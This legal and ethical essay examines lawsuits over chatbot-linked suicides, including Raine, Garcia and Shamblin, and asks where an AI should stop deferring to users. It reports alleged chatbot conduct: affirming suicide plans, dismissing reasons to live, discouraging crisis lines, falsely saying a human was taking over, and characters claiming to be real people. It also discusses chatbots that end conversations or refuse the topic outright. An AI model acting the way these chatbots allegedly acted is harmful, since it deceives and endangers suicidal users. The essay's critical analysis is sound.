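The Raines had asked a court for parental controls, and OpenAI introduced its own about a month after they sued, before any judge had ruled on the request. In that sense, a lawsuit can change a product without a verdict, though it cannot guarantee that the product will work. The Raines might reasonably object that an alert their son could have avoided by not linking his account is less than they requested.

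### Privacy and lost support

Most of these protections require a company to learn more about its users. Age prediction analyses adults' behaviour to find minors, and an adult misclassified as a minor may have to submit a photograph or identity document to correct the error. Parental alerts and Trusted Contact can lead to a reviewer reading private messages. Safety summaries keep a record of someone's worst moments, even if only for a limited time.

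In their suits, the states object both that OpenAI collects children's data and that it takes too little care to find out which users are children. These demands are hard to satisfy together, because a company has to examine some information about a user before it knows whether he is a child. It could reduce but not eliminate the conflict by using age signals only to determine age and deleting them quickly.

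Privacy also helps protect teenagers. A teenager may ask a chatbot about his sexuality, or about a violent father, because he believes nobody at home will find out. If he learns that staff may contact his parents, he may avoid the subject or move to a service with fewer safeguards. OpenAI notifies parents without giving them the transcripts, which is a sensible compromise, though even a brief alert can reveal a great deal.

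Other users object to losing something they valued. Turley explained the routing system after what he called "strong reactions to 4o responses". An adult who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner could get a different model while writing about something painful, and the change could feel like a rebuke for raising it. Identifying the active model only when he asks does little to help, because he first has to notice the switch.

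Teenagers on Character.AI lost more, because the ban ended conversations that some of them had kept up for months. The company reduced their hours gradually, acknowledging that an abrupt ending might be hard on them. It is unclear where they went. Duffy cites a Pew Research Center study in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used chatbots every day. Some may have turned to friends, and others to a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

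## How the courts have treated the claims so far

No judge or jury has yet decided what a chatbot maker owes a suicidal user, and Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors without a court order. The closest ruling is a 49-page order issued in May 2025 by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* To decide whether Megan Garcia's untested claims could go ahead, Judge Anne Conway had to address several questions that will come up again in *Raine*.

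### What happened to Garcia's claims

| Claim | Result | Judge Conway's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Went ahead | The app is a product so far as the claim concerns its design |
| Negligence | Went ahead | Releasing the app allegedly created a foreseeable risk that its makers could control |
| Breach of a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for under-16s | Went ahead | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted |
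| Failure to warn | Went ahead | Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers |
| Deceptive trade practices | Went ahead | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people, and Sewell allegedly believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Went ahead | It was too early to say whether use of the app was a fair return for Sewell's data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough in law and was not directed at Garcia |

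The claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which would most directly have punished cruel words, failed. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact before they call conduct outrageous, and a chatbot can only send messages. The surviving claims are about how the companies built, released and sold the app.

Judge Conway kept Google in the case too. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to the app, supplied computing services the app could not run without, and knew from internal research that such models were dangerous. If so, Google might be liable as the maker of a defective component and for knowingly helping Character Technologies.

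Judge Conway postponed deciding whether the court had jurisdiction over the two founders. She gave Garcia time to gather evidence and allowed the founders to object again after 90 days. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), by Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, overstated the ruling by saying the court had jurisdiction because of the founders' personal involvement.

The judge later refused to let the defendants appeal before trial, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties then settled. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026, allowing 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the suit, and that the companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

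No appeal court reviewed the order, and other judges are free to disagree with it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope". He thought it equally possible that such suits would overwhelm the AI industry.

### The cases still open

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court paused the coordinated California cases, including any challenge to the complaints, until a judge could take charge of them. OpenAI had supported coordination, which has an advantage for a defendant with one main legal argument. A single ruling that ChatGPT is a service could weaken every suit in the group, though a ruling the other way would be just as far-reaching.

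Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. In August he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also names Microsoft as a defendant. As of early December, he did not appear to have ruled publicly on OpenAI's challenge to the complaints, and it was unclear whether he had set a first trial date.

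*Lyons v. OpenAI* is going ahead separately in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. His mother's estate had already sued in state court, and OpenAI asked the federal court to halt *Lyons* in favor of that case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

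That decision settled only where the case would be heard, not whether OpenAI is liable. But the judge's reasons, quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, matter for later cases. He thought ChatGPT might have caused one death without legally causing the other. He also pointed out that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew or should have known about, and that the risk of suicide may differ from the risk of violence to others. Showing that a company knew its chatbot could deepen despair might therefore do little to help a plaintiff in a case about paranoia.

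### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, the National Law Review reports. If Judge Schulman agrees that it is a service, the Raines would lose their strict liability claims but could still sue for negligence.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. The law usually defines a product as a physical thing that a business sells, though the definition includes some intangibles, such as electricity. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that social media belongs with these exceptions because the companies supply the same platform to billions of people and give nobody an individual, human service. ChatGPT fits that argument less well because it writes a new reply for each user. But no person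 writes those replies, and a defect in the model could affect every user at once.

California's trial courts have disagreed about whether apps are products. In 2023 one judge held that Facebook was more like a service. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, McLaughlin (2023) let a claim proceed because the plaintiff had alleged that Uber's app was a product, which was enough at that stage. Neither ruling binds Judge Schulman.

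Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia objected to its design, but not where Garcia objected to "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged design defects were the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She classed the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. But she added that those conversations could harm Sewell only because of the alleged design defects, so they remain relevant to how the defects allegedly caused harm.

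This line is fairly easy to draw for a film, where one person writes the script and another makes the disc. It is harder to draw for a language model, which has no script. The model's tendency to agree with users comes from training choices, which look like design, but users encounter it only as words. Judge Conway did not have to decide which side of the line this sycophancy falls on, but it is central to *Raine*.

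A workable test for whether a claim concerns a product defect might be whether the family objects to how the model tends to respond or to one particular reply. Engineers can measure how often a model accepts a user's hopeless belief across thousands of conversations, and can change that rate by retraining the model, so this tendency looks like a property of the product. Under this test, a single terrible reply would be evidence of a defect but not the defect itself, and families would need OpenAI's test results as well as their children's chats.

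The plaintiffs would also have to show that the design was defective. The California Supreme Court set out two ways to do this in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is one of the Raines' arguments. Or the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

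Weighing a design's risks usually involves comparing it with a safer design. The National Law Review doubts that chatbots suit this exercise, because even their developers cannot explain why a model chooses particular words, and it quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how opaque these systems are. This seems to overstate the difficulty. A carmaker can compare two braking systems on a test track without a complete theory of friction, and OpenAI has published comparisons of older and newer models on conversations about self-harm.

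Whether the Raines can use those comparisons may depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. California normally stops plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make one. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI's October 2025 retraining could be evidence that a safer model was feasible.

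A product liability ruling would mainly limit the deference a company builds into its model for all users. It could require age checks, or training that makes the model less ready to accept a user's despair. It would do less about a model that is safe on average but gives one boy dreadful advice.

### Is its output protected speech?

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's free speech guarantee barred all of Garcia's claims. A chatbot is not a person and has no rights of its own, so the company relied on its users' right to receive what the characters write. Judge Conway let it assert that right for them, much as the Supreme Court in 1976 let a beer seller assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy his beer. The company was making a constitutional argument for deference to users, that they chose these conversations and a court should not take them away.

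But the users' right matters only if the output is speech, and at that stage Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it was. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. She replied that it had not explained how the two kinds of character were alike, or why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that software written to remove posts expressing a particular view carries out a human choice, but that an AI tool that itself determines what counts as hateful may not.

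The Tech Justice Law Project told the public that the outputs "are not protected speech". Judge Conway did not go that far, and the company could have raised the point again on fuller evidence if it had not settled. On the other side, the free speech group FIRE complains in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she gave the issue "only a cursory analysis".

FIRE's complaint has some merit, because people do choose what a chatbot will express. OpenAI's Model Spec contains pages of these choices, including sample replies. The more closely a company specifies its model's answers, the stronger its claim to be expressing something through them, and the harder it is for the company to call a harmful answer an accident.

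Even if a chatbot's output is speech, a court would have to decide what kind of speech it is. The closest California precedent is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which parents sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their 19-year-old son died by suicide while listening to Osbourne's music. The Court of Appeal rejected the suit, holding that the First Amendment protected the songs because they were not aimed at causing an immediate suicide and were not likely to cause one.

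The judges in *McCollum* also explained why an earlier case had come out differently. In 1975 the state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest sent teenagers racing after a disc jockey's car, which led to another driver's death. The station urged its listeners on live, while Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and was not addressing any particular listener. A chatbot resembles the station in this respect, since it writes to one person and responds to what that person has just said.

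The comparison helps the families most in cases where a chatbot steered the user. Asking a boy not to leave a sign that would make someone stop him comes close to live urging. Telling him that his timing makes sense is less like urging, but it is still a response approving of his plan, which a record cannot give a listener.

If courts give chatbot replies full free-speech protection, the law could do little to stop chatbots from deferring to users in what they say. A rule requiring a chatbot to contradict a hopeless user would be especially vulnerable to challenge, because it would compel speech as well as restrict it. Age limits would raise fewer difficulties, though they would also restrict what young people may receive. If courts give the replies no protection, a legislature could ban chatbots from mentioning suicide at all, even to a crime novelist at work or a frightened parent asking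 about warning signs.

Chatbot makers may also turn to Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. Judge Conway did not rule on it. It seems a poor fit because the company's own model writes the replies. Futurism's *Bells Tolling* also notes this difference from social media. Character.AI would have had a slightly better argument than OpenAI, since its users write the characters' descriptions and could once edit the characters' replies.

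### Did the company owe the user a duty?

Negligence requires a duty of care, and courts have been slow to impose a duty to prevent another person's suicide. In Florida the usual exception is for those who take custody of a person, such as a hospital that admits a patient. Garcia conceded that nobody at Character Technologies had physical custody of her son, but argued that the company's control over its app was enough. Judge Conway found that she had cited no authority for this.

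The court let the negligence claim proceed under a broader rule, that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others must reduce it or make sure precautions are taken. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, released the app anyway and could have controlled the risk. This duty applies to the public at large and would require sensible precautions before release and reasonable safety afterwards, but it would not clearly require the company to act when a particular user mentions suicide.

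California's leading case is less favourable to families. Kenneth Nally, aged 24, died by suicide after pastors at his church counselled him, and his parents argued that the pastors should have sent him to a psychiatrist. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty. The court feared that liability would discourage people from offering counselling, and it saw no clear way to define who would be liable.

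OpenAI could argue that a general assistant is even further from a therapist than a pastor is. But the Raines say ChatGPT was in effect practising psychotherapy, which would take it outside the protection *Nally* gives to ordinary counsellors. They also accuse it of making Adam's danger worse, whereas the Nallys mainly complained that the pastors had done too little. Courts are generally more willing to find that someone had a duty if they added to a danger than if they failed to relieve it.

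This makes the difference between steering and deference legally useful. The chatbot's alleged advice to avoid opening up to his mother is an act. Failing to suggest a doctor is an omission, and *Nally* is a serious obstacle to suing over it. Agreement falls between the two, because calling a plan coherent is an act, though a small one.

Another question is whether a company knows what its users tell its chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, sued over a mass shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning. That argument would be weaker in *Raine*, where Adam allegedly described four suicide attempts and OpenAI's software may have scored his messages as dangerous. But a judge might still require proof that an employee knew, in which case a company would reduce its legal risk by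 not having staff review users' messages.

### Did the chatbot cause the death?

Judge Conway said little about causation, because Garcia only had to allege it plausibly. She found Garcia's claim that humanlike characters had led Sewell to read too much meaning into their messages sufficient. She did not decide whether a suicide breaks the legal chain between a defendant's conduct and the death.

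Courts traditionally held that suicide broke the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the death, because they considered it the person's free choice. California softened this rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), which held that a careless defendant is liable if he caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to die, but not if the person understood the act and could have held back. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable in either case if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

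This rule would help OpenAI, though its effect in these cases would be odd. Weeks of calm planning suggest that a person kept some control, so the transcripts in which ChatGPT allegedly discussed Adam's plan with him could also support the company's defence. The Raines can reply that suicide was the danger the safeguards were supposed to prevent. Courts do not usually let a defendant escape liability because the victim's own act caused the harm the defendant should have guarded against.

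Criminal law also shows that a suicide does not always relieve others of responsibility. In the petition that led to the San Francisco order, the other families' lawyers cite the section of California's Penal Code that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. But the section doesn't fit a company whose software encouraged someone against the company's written rules, because a model has no intentions that a prosecutor could prove, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff wanted the model to encourage suicide.

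OpenAI's defence is mostly factual. According to its answer to the complaint, quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, ChatGPT repeatedly refused to respond to many of Adam's questions about self-harm. The company also points to his earlier suicidal thoughts. These do not defeat the claim, because California law requires only that a defendant's conduct be a substantial factor in the harm, but they do make it harder to show that Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently.

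Much depends on the evidence about each individual death. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 people in some group would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot, and that 15 die with it. The chatbot has caused five deaths. But without further evidence, each of the 15 families can show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused their relative's death. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that something is more likely than not, so all 15 could lose. If 25 people died instead, the chance would be 60% for each family and all 25 could win, including the 10 whose relatives would have died anyway.

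Transcripts can show that a family's case is stronger or weaker than that average. The most useful ones would show that a person was about to tell someone, or to put off the decision, until a reply changed his mind. Causation would therefore be easiest to prove for replies sent shortly before a death and for replies that discouraged the person from telling someone or waiting. It would be hard to prove for months of gentle agreement, because nobody can isolate the effect.

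### Do misuse and the terms of use defeat the claim?

Product makers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, though they are not liable for every strange use of their products. OpenAI lists misuse among the possible causes of Adam's death, but it would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a suicidal teenager using its chatbot, since its own rules already covered suicidal users.

Misuse could still reduce the family's damages. California courts have compared the fault of both sides in strict liability cases since 1978, so a jury could in principle assign some of the blame to Adam. Jurors may be reluctant to blame a 16-year-old, and OpenAI's lawyers would take a risk by asking them to.

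Contract terms are even weaker against a minor, who can usually cancel, or "disaffirm," an agreement. Garcia had disaffirmed any agreement her son made, and Judge Conway let her unjust enrichment claim continue. The terms might be more effective against adults.

The defendants in *Garcia* also objected that the plaintiff had not claimed to monitor her son's technology or to read the warnings that come with software. Judge Conway knew of no rule that required a plaintiff to claim either. At trial, however, a Florida plaintiff who ignored a warning, or already knew of the danger, would lose a claim for failure to warn. A warning that almost nobody reads can therefore shield a company from liability while doing little to protect users.

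If courts accepted OpenAI's argument in full, the law would hardly limit chatbots' deference to users. A company could forbid talk of self-harm in its terms, let its chatbot discuss it anyway, and then blame the user for raising the subject. A foreseeability rule is stricter because it requires the chatbot to remain reasonably safe for users who violate the terms.

### The states' suits

State attorneys general can avoid some of these difficulties because they are suing over what OpenAI told the public. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued in October are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but they use the same outside lawyers and their complaints share large identical passages. Counting Florida's earlier suit, nine state courts may now consider much the same claims and could reach different answers.

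A state that accuses OpenAI of misleading parents about safety generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It can use deaths and dangerous replies as evidence that the company's promises were false. The states also allege that sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion manipulate users and make them dependent. Some claims go well beyond deference, such as Montana's claim under its privacy law and Iowa's separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

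States have also sued Character Technologies. Frances and Pierre (2026), two psychiatrists, mention a suit by Kentucky over unfair and misleading practices. Pennsylvania has sued over a character that allegedly posed as a doctor, according to an NPR headline cited in AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for May 6, 2026* (2026). Judge Conway noted that Garcia never alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters held real licences. This was a gap in Garcia's deception claim that a state might not face.

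Deception law would limit how far a company's description of its chatbot could differ from the chatbot's behavior. A company could comply by making the chatbot safer or by no longer promising that it is safe, but the second option would leave a lonely user no better off.

### Why liability is a poor guide to good behaviour

A user who was going to end his life but changed his mind after a long conversation with a chatbot has no reason to sue, so courts see only the cases in which a chatbot may have failed someone. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST, argues that strict liability for AI shows "epistemological arrogance" because judges would be penalising systems whose benefits they cannot observe.

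Suppose one chatbot keeps talking to suicidal users, and in a year it prevents 30 deaths and contributes to five. Another ends the conversation at the first mention of suicide, prevents no deaths, and leaves no transcript that anyone could blame for one. The first chatbot is much better for its users, but its maker is the one facing five lawsuits. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. McGinnis's argument also has less force against a test that weighs benefits as well as risks, as one of California's does, although a jury applying that test would have to weigh statistics against a dead child's messages.

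The law of duty can discourage help in a similar way. If a company's responsibility grows as it takes more charge of a user's safety, a company that reviews alerts and contacts relatives may owe that user a greater duty than one that does neither. The judges in *Nally* had the same worry about pastors. Legislatures could address this by protecting companies that make a reasonable attempt to help, but they would have to define a reasonable attempt carefully so that a helpline banner alone would not qualify.

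Liability also misses real harms that involve no physical injury. If a sycophantic chatbot praises the accountant's bakery and she loses her savings, product liability would not normally cover her loss, because it is purely financial. A teenager would also struggle to sue over a chatbot that had gradually replaced his friends.

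## Where deference should end for minors and for adults

Courts rule after a death, but a developer has to decide beforehand whose wishes its chatbot will follow. That decision is easiest to defend when the user is a child.

### Why minors are the easier case

An adult can say that his life is his own business, but a 14-year-old who says so is still his parents' responsibility. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children should be treated differently because they can use some of their rights only once they have grown up, and other people must protect those rights until then. On this view, someone who stops a boy from dying protects his ability to make his own decisions at 25.

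Mistaken restrictions also harm minors less. If a chatbot wrongly refuses a 16-year-old a romantic role-play, he can have one in two years, while an adult under the same rule never can. Minors also usually have a parent who can step in. Most people would accept a chatbot alerting the parents of a suicidal 14-year-old, but far fewer would accept this for a 40-year-old.

A minor's judgment still has value. Adam Raine's wish for someone to find him was wiser than the chatbot's alleged reply, and a teenager who begs a chatbot not to involve his father may have a very good reason.

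On 16 September 2025, the day Adam's father testified to the Senate, OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that the company treats teenagers differently from adults and puts their safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. ChatGPT would also not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing.

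Taken literally, the ban on discussion goes too far. A chatbot that may not discuss suicide cannot ask a boy whether he is considering it, and it would be little help to a student writing an essay on *Hamlet*. OpenAI's rules for teenagers, published that December, are better because they have the model bring in a trusted adult without ruling out the subject.

### The adults in the lawsuits

On 6 November 2025, Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project announced seven suits, six of which concern adults (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025). A rule covering only minors would not have protected those adults. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside had already warned, in a broadcast carried by KVPR (2025), that vulnerable young adults were also at risk.

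Zane Shamblin had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University when he died by suicide on 25 July 2025, aged 23. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of his last conversation with ChatGPT, and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages, for the CNN article *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’*. The early replies were good. When he wrote in January 2024 that he had talked to his father about finding a therapist, ChatGPT praised the father's support and encouraged Zane to go ahead. By the end of that year, he and the chatbot were exchanging slang like old friends.

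He first hinted at suicidal thoughts on 2 June 2025. ChatGPT affirmed his right to be angry and tired, and also recommended the 988 helpline deep in a long message. Two weeks later, his parents could not reach him and asked the police to check on him. The next day he wondered how soon he should answer their texts, and ChatGPT replied, "You don't owe them immediacy." That would be unremarkable and even true advice for most 23-year-olds, but it was dangerous for a man who had stopped speaking to his family and had mentioned suicide that month.

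His last conversation with ChatGPT lasted more than four and a half hours. He said that he intended to die that night. ChatGPT mostly responded with affirmation, wrote "I'm not here to stop you", and gave him a helpline number only near the end. It occasionally suggested that he could change his mind, but it also dismissed two reasons to live that he brought up. When he regretted that he would miss his brother's graduation, it told him this was just timing. When he mentioned that his cat had kept him from suicide as a teenager, it replied that he would see her again after his death.

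OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking," said it was reviewing the filings, and pointed to its October model update. The wording of the messages is better established than most of what the families allege because journalists read the messages themselves, but it cannot show whether a different conversation would have saved him. His parents' suit is the only one of the group to allege manslaughter as well as the deliberate encouragement of suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

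Three other adult cases raise different problems. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment on such suits, and no court has tested these accounts.

Joshua Enneking, from Florida, died in August 2025. His lawyers give his age as 26, though the petition filed with the San Francisco Superior Court also gives it as 32. He had asked ChatGPT what would lead it to report a conversation, and it allegedly answered that this was rare and usually happened only for imminent plans with specifics. On the day he died, he gave it specifics for hours. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* calls this "a clear cry for help" and says that no system of human review existed. Someone who had asked the question to avoid being reported would hardly go on to supply the details he had been told could lead to a report.

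Joe Ceccanti, 48, ran a project in Oregon to house people in need. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT presented itself as a sentient being and encouraged his delusions about time and the cosmos. He stopped using it at his wife's request, had a psychiatric breakdown and went to hospital, then started using it again and quit therapy. In the lawyers' summary, he never tells ChatGPT that he plans to die.

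Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died on 2 July 2025, and her mother sued in June 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT suggested a crisis line but immediately dropped the suggestion when Alice objected that such lines only call the police or hang up. It told her that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" for people like her. It also said that it would not help her die, but when she then wrote that there was no other way out, it answered that it would probably feel the same in her position.

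### The case for deferring to adults

An adult may refuse treatment that would save her life, or climb a mountain where a large share of climbers die, without having to convince anyone that the choice is wise. The right to decide would protect very little if it covered only sensible choices. She also keeps that right when she is unhappy. Doctors and courts presume that adults can decide for themselves, including adults with a psychiatric diagnosis. Carrier had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder in high school, and she had since graduated with honours and held a programming job. A chatbot that treated her diagnosis as proof of incapacity would have been wrong about her on almost every day she used it.

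Privacy is another consideration. Altman wants the law to protect conversations with an AI to the same degree as those with a doctor or lawyer, because people now take the same kinds of private concerns to it. But therapists can generally break a confidence when a client's life is in serious danger, and Altman makes a similar exception, under which staff may review threats to someone's life. He does not make clear whether this includes the user's own. The analogy therefore supports privacy much more strongly for an adult who describes dark thoughts than for one who describes an imminent suicide plan.

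Being able to speak without being reported is valuable in itself. Carrier and Enneking both used ChatGPT to talk about gender identity, which many people hide from their families for years. Carrier also had some reason to distrust crisis lines, and she might have told ChatGPT nothing if she had expected it to call the police.

Refusals and lectures can do harm even when the advice in them is right. Someone who explains why he won't ring a helpline, then gets the number again in the same words, learns that being honest only gets him a scripted reply. Zane Shamblin's father described a similar difficulty as a parent. His son was a young man, and he did not want to burn bridges with him. The parents had every reason to ask the police to check on Zane in June, but the check did not restore contact. Officers broke down the door, Zane rang his parents to apologise, and that was the last time they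 spoke.

According to Altman, OpenAI staff phrase the principle as "Treat our adult users like adults." His hardest example is an adult who wants help with a story in which a character dies by suicide. He writes that ChatGPT should help with the story but by default should not give instructions for suicide.

These arguments make a strong case against reporting adults, and a fairly strong one against cutting them off. They do much less to justify what ChatGPT allegedly wrote. Autonomy gives people a claim against interference, but not a claim to a company's help, still less to its praise. ChatGPT could have declined to praise Shamblin's plan without restricting his freedom. California law makes the same distinction, banning deliberate help with a suicide but not punishing the person who attempts it.

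Respecting a person's choices also requires telling him the truth. On Shamblin's last night, ChatGPT told him that a human was taking over the conversation, but his parents' suit says it had no way to arrange that. Deference to him does not justify that message. If Enneking was waiting for rescue, as his lawyers believe, respecting his choice would have meant reporting him.

A month after his statement about teenagers, Altman wrote that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from other users, as Kuznia and colleagues report. He was admitting that age could not be the only dividing line. His statement did not settle how OpenAI would recognise adults in crisis or how it would treat them differently.

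### When is a choice not really one's own?

Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) is the standard defence of soft paternalism, the view that others may stop a person from making a dangerous choice if it is substantially involuntary, or delay him long enough to find out whether it is. Feinberg thought a fully voluntary choice should stand, however foolish. The classic example is John Stuart Mill's. A man is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Anyone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

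In Feinberg's account, a choice has to be more voluntary the greater the possible harm and the harder it would be to undo. An accountant who resigns because she dreads Mondays is not at her most reflective, but she could find another job, so her choice faces a lower standard. A decision to die has to meet the highest standard. Strong emotion, drink, false beliefs and mental illness all count against a decision being voluntary.

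Shamblin's choice looks doubtful by this test. He had been drinking for hours, it was four in the morning, his parents had seen him decline for months, and a source he trusted had been telling him untrue things. But he had also thought about suicide for at least seven weeks, and he wrote about it calmly. An outsider could not be sure. For a soft paternalist, that uncertainty justifies delay but not permanent control over him.

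The best evidence for delay is that the intention to die often passes. Richard Seiden (1978) traced 515 people who had been physically stopped from attempting suicide at one site in California. After an average of more than 26 years, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002) reviewed studies of people treated in hospital after self-harm and found that roughly 2% died by suicide within a year and about 7% over nine years or more. The great majority did not die by suicide, but these rates are far higher than in the general population, so these people needed help for a long time.

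Neither study shows that the survivors were glad to be alive. Many of the hospital patients may never have wanted to die. A crisis that passes can also come back, as it allegedly did for Adam Raine. The part of a crisis that passes is usually the intention to act immediately, so a delay may be enough if it outlasts that intention.

The stakes are lopsided, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 adults intend to die tonight, and 90 of them have a settled wish that no reflection would change. Delaying all 100 by a week means those 90 live a combined 90 weeks they did not want. If the other ten each live another 40 years, they gain a combined 400 years, or about 20,800 weeks.

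The calculation comes out much the same next week and the week after, so anyone who relied on it alone would never let the 90 go. The idea of voluntariness itself poses a worse danger. If distress makes a choice involuntary, and a wish to die is proof of distress, then no wish to die could ever count as voluntary, and the test would justify overruling anyone who is suffering. A widower who says he has had enough, or a woman exhausted by years of pain, would lose the right to be believed because they were unhappy.

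Feinberg's theory can resist this only if the evidence of impairment comes from something other than the wish itself, such as heavy drinking, a delusion, or a change of mind within an hour. The interference also has to end once it is clear whether the wish is voluntary. A chatbot would struggle to meet both conditions. It cannot examine anyone or talk to the family, and its company's interest in avoiding lawsuits and keeping users could bias its judgment in either direction. It will almost never know enough to be sure that a wish to die is voluntary. This uncertainty gives equally good reason for it never to help with suicide and for not letting it overrule people indefinitely on its own authority.

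### Assisted dying

Some adults who tell a chatbot that they want to die are asking about something lawful. More than ten American states let a doctor help a terminally ill adult die on request. In California, two doctors must agree that the patient has six months or less to live and is capable of deciding, and the patient has to ask more than once. If either doctor sees signs of a mental disorder, a specialist must assess the patient. Under the state's End of Life Option Act, a death that follows its terms is not suicide for any legal purpose.

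A 71-year-old with terminal cancer who asks ChatGPT how to apply is therefore asking a legal and medical question. Responding with a helpline number and a paragraph of concern would misinterpret her question, and she may well feel insulted.

Laws like California's put something close to Feinberg's view into practice. Doctors check that the choice is voluntary and then defer to it. A chatbot can't carry out these checks, but it can tell her who qualifies, what her doctors will want to know, and how other patients have raised the subject with their children. It still shouldn't advise her on ending her life by herself, because the checks are what justify deferring to her. Nor should it suggest assisted dying to a patient who hasn't brought it up, because that would steer the patient toward death.

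Cases just outside the law on assisted dying are harder. In 2021 Canada stopped requiring that an applicant's natural death be reasonably foreseeable, and in 2024 its Parliament postponed until March 2027 a plan to include people whose only condition is a mental illness. Suppose a user in Montreal, in Carrier's position, had asked whether she might qualify. A plain answer would be accurate but might also confirm her belief that nothing else could end the pain. The best reply probably gives the legal position in a sentence or two and then asks what has made her think about it. A law student who only wanted the fact would find the question mildly annoying, but it still seems worth asking.

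Even age gives no clean answer here. Belgium has allowed euthanasia for some terminally ill minors since 2014, with their parents' consent.

### Five limits, tried on three cases

A developer could end deference at any of five points: when the user is under 18, when their judgment seems impaired, when the harm at stake is irreversible, when they have stated a plan, or when they have come to depend on the chatbot. The table applies each limit to the three best-documented cases. Its dates rest on the assumptions that the families' accounts are right and that the system recognised each condition when it arose, so they are the earliest at which deference could have ended.

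| Limit | Setzer (14) | Raine (16) | Shamblin (23) | Whom it would wrongly restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | From his first use in April 2023 | From his first use in September 2024 | Never | A 17-year-old novelist, and adults whom the system takes for minors |
| Impaired judgment | Unclear, since the best evidence was in his journal | Arguably by December 2024 | Arguably in June 2025, more clearly on the last night | Grieving or mentally ill people who can decide for themselves |
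| Irreversible harm | When he first mentioned suicide, on an unknown date | December 2024 | 2 June 2025 | Patients asking about assisted dying or permanent surgery |
| Stated plan | Perhaps never, since his last message was ambiguous | By 22 March 2025 at the latest | The last night | Crime writers, and people describing a plan they have given up |
| Dependence | Before February 2024 | By March 2025 | By the summer of 2025 | Housebound people with little other company |

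Age gives by far the most warning, because it applies before anything has gone wrong. An age rule could have kept Setzer out of the romance altogether. But it would not have covered Shamblin, Enneking, Ceccanti or Carrier, who were adults, and it works only if the company knows how old the user is. The cutoff is also arbitrary, since the company would involve a boy's parents when he is 17 years and 11 months old but respect his privacy a month later.

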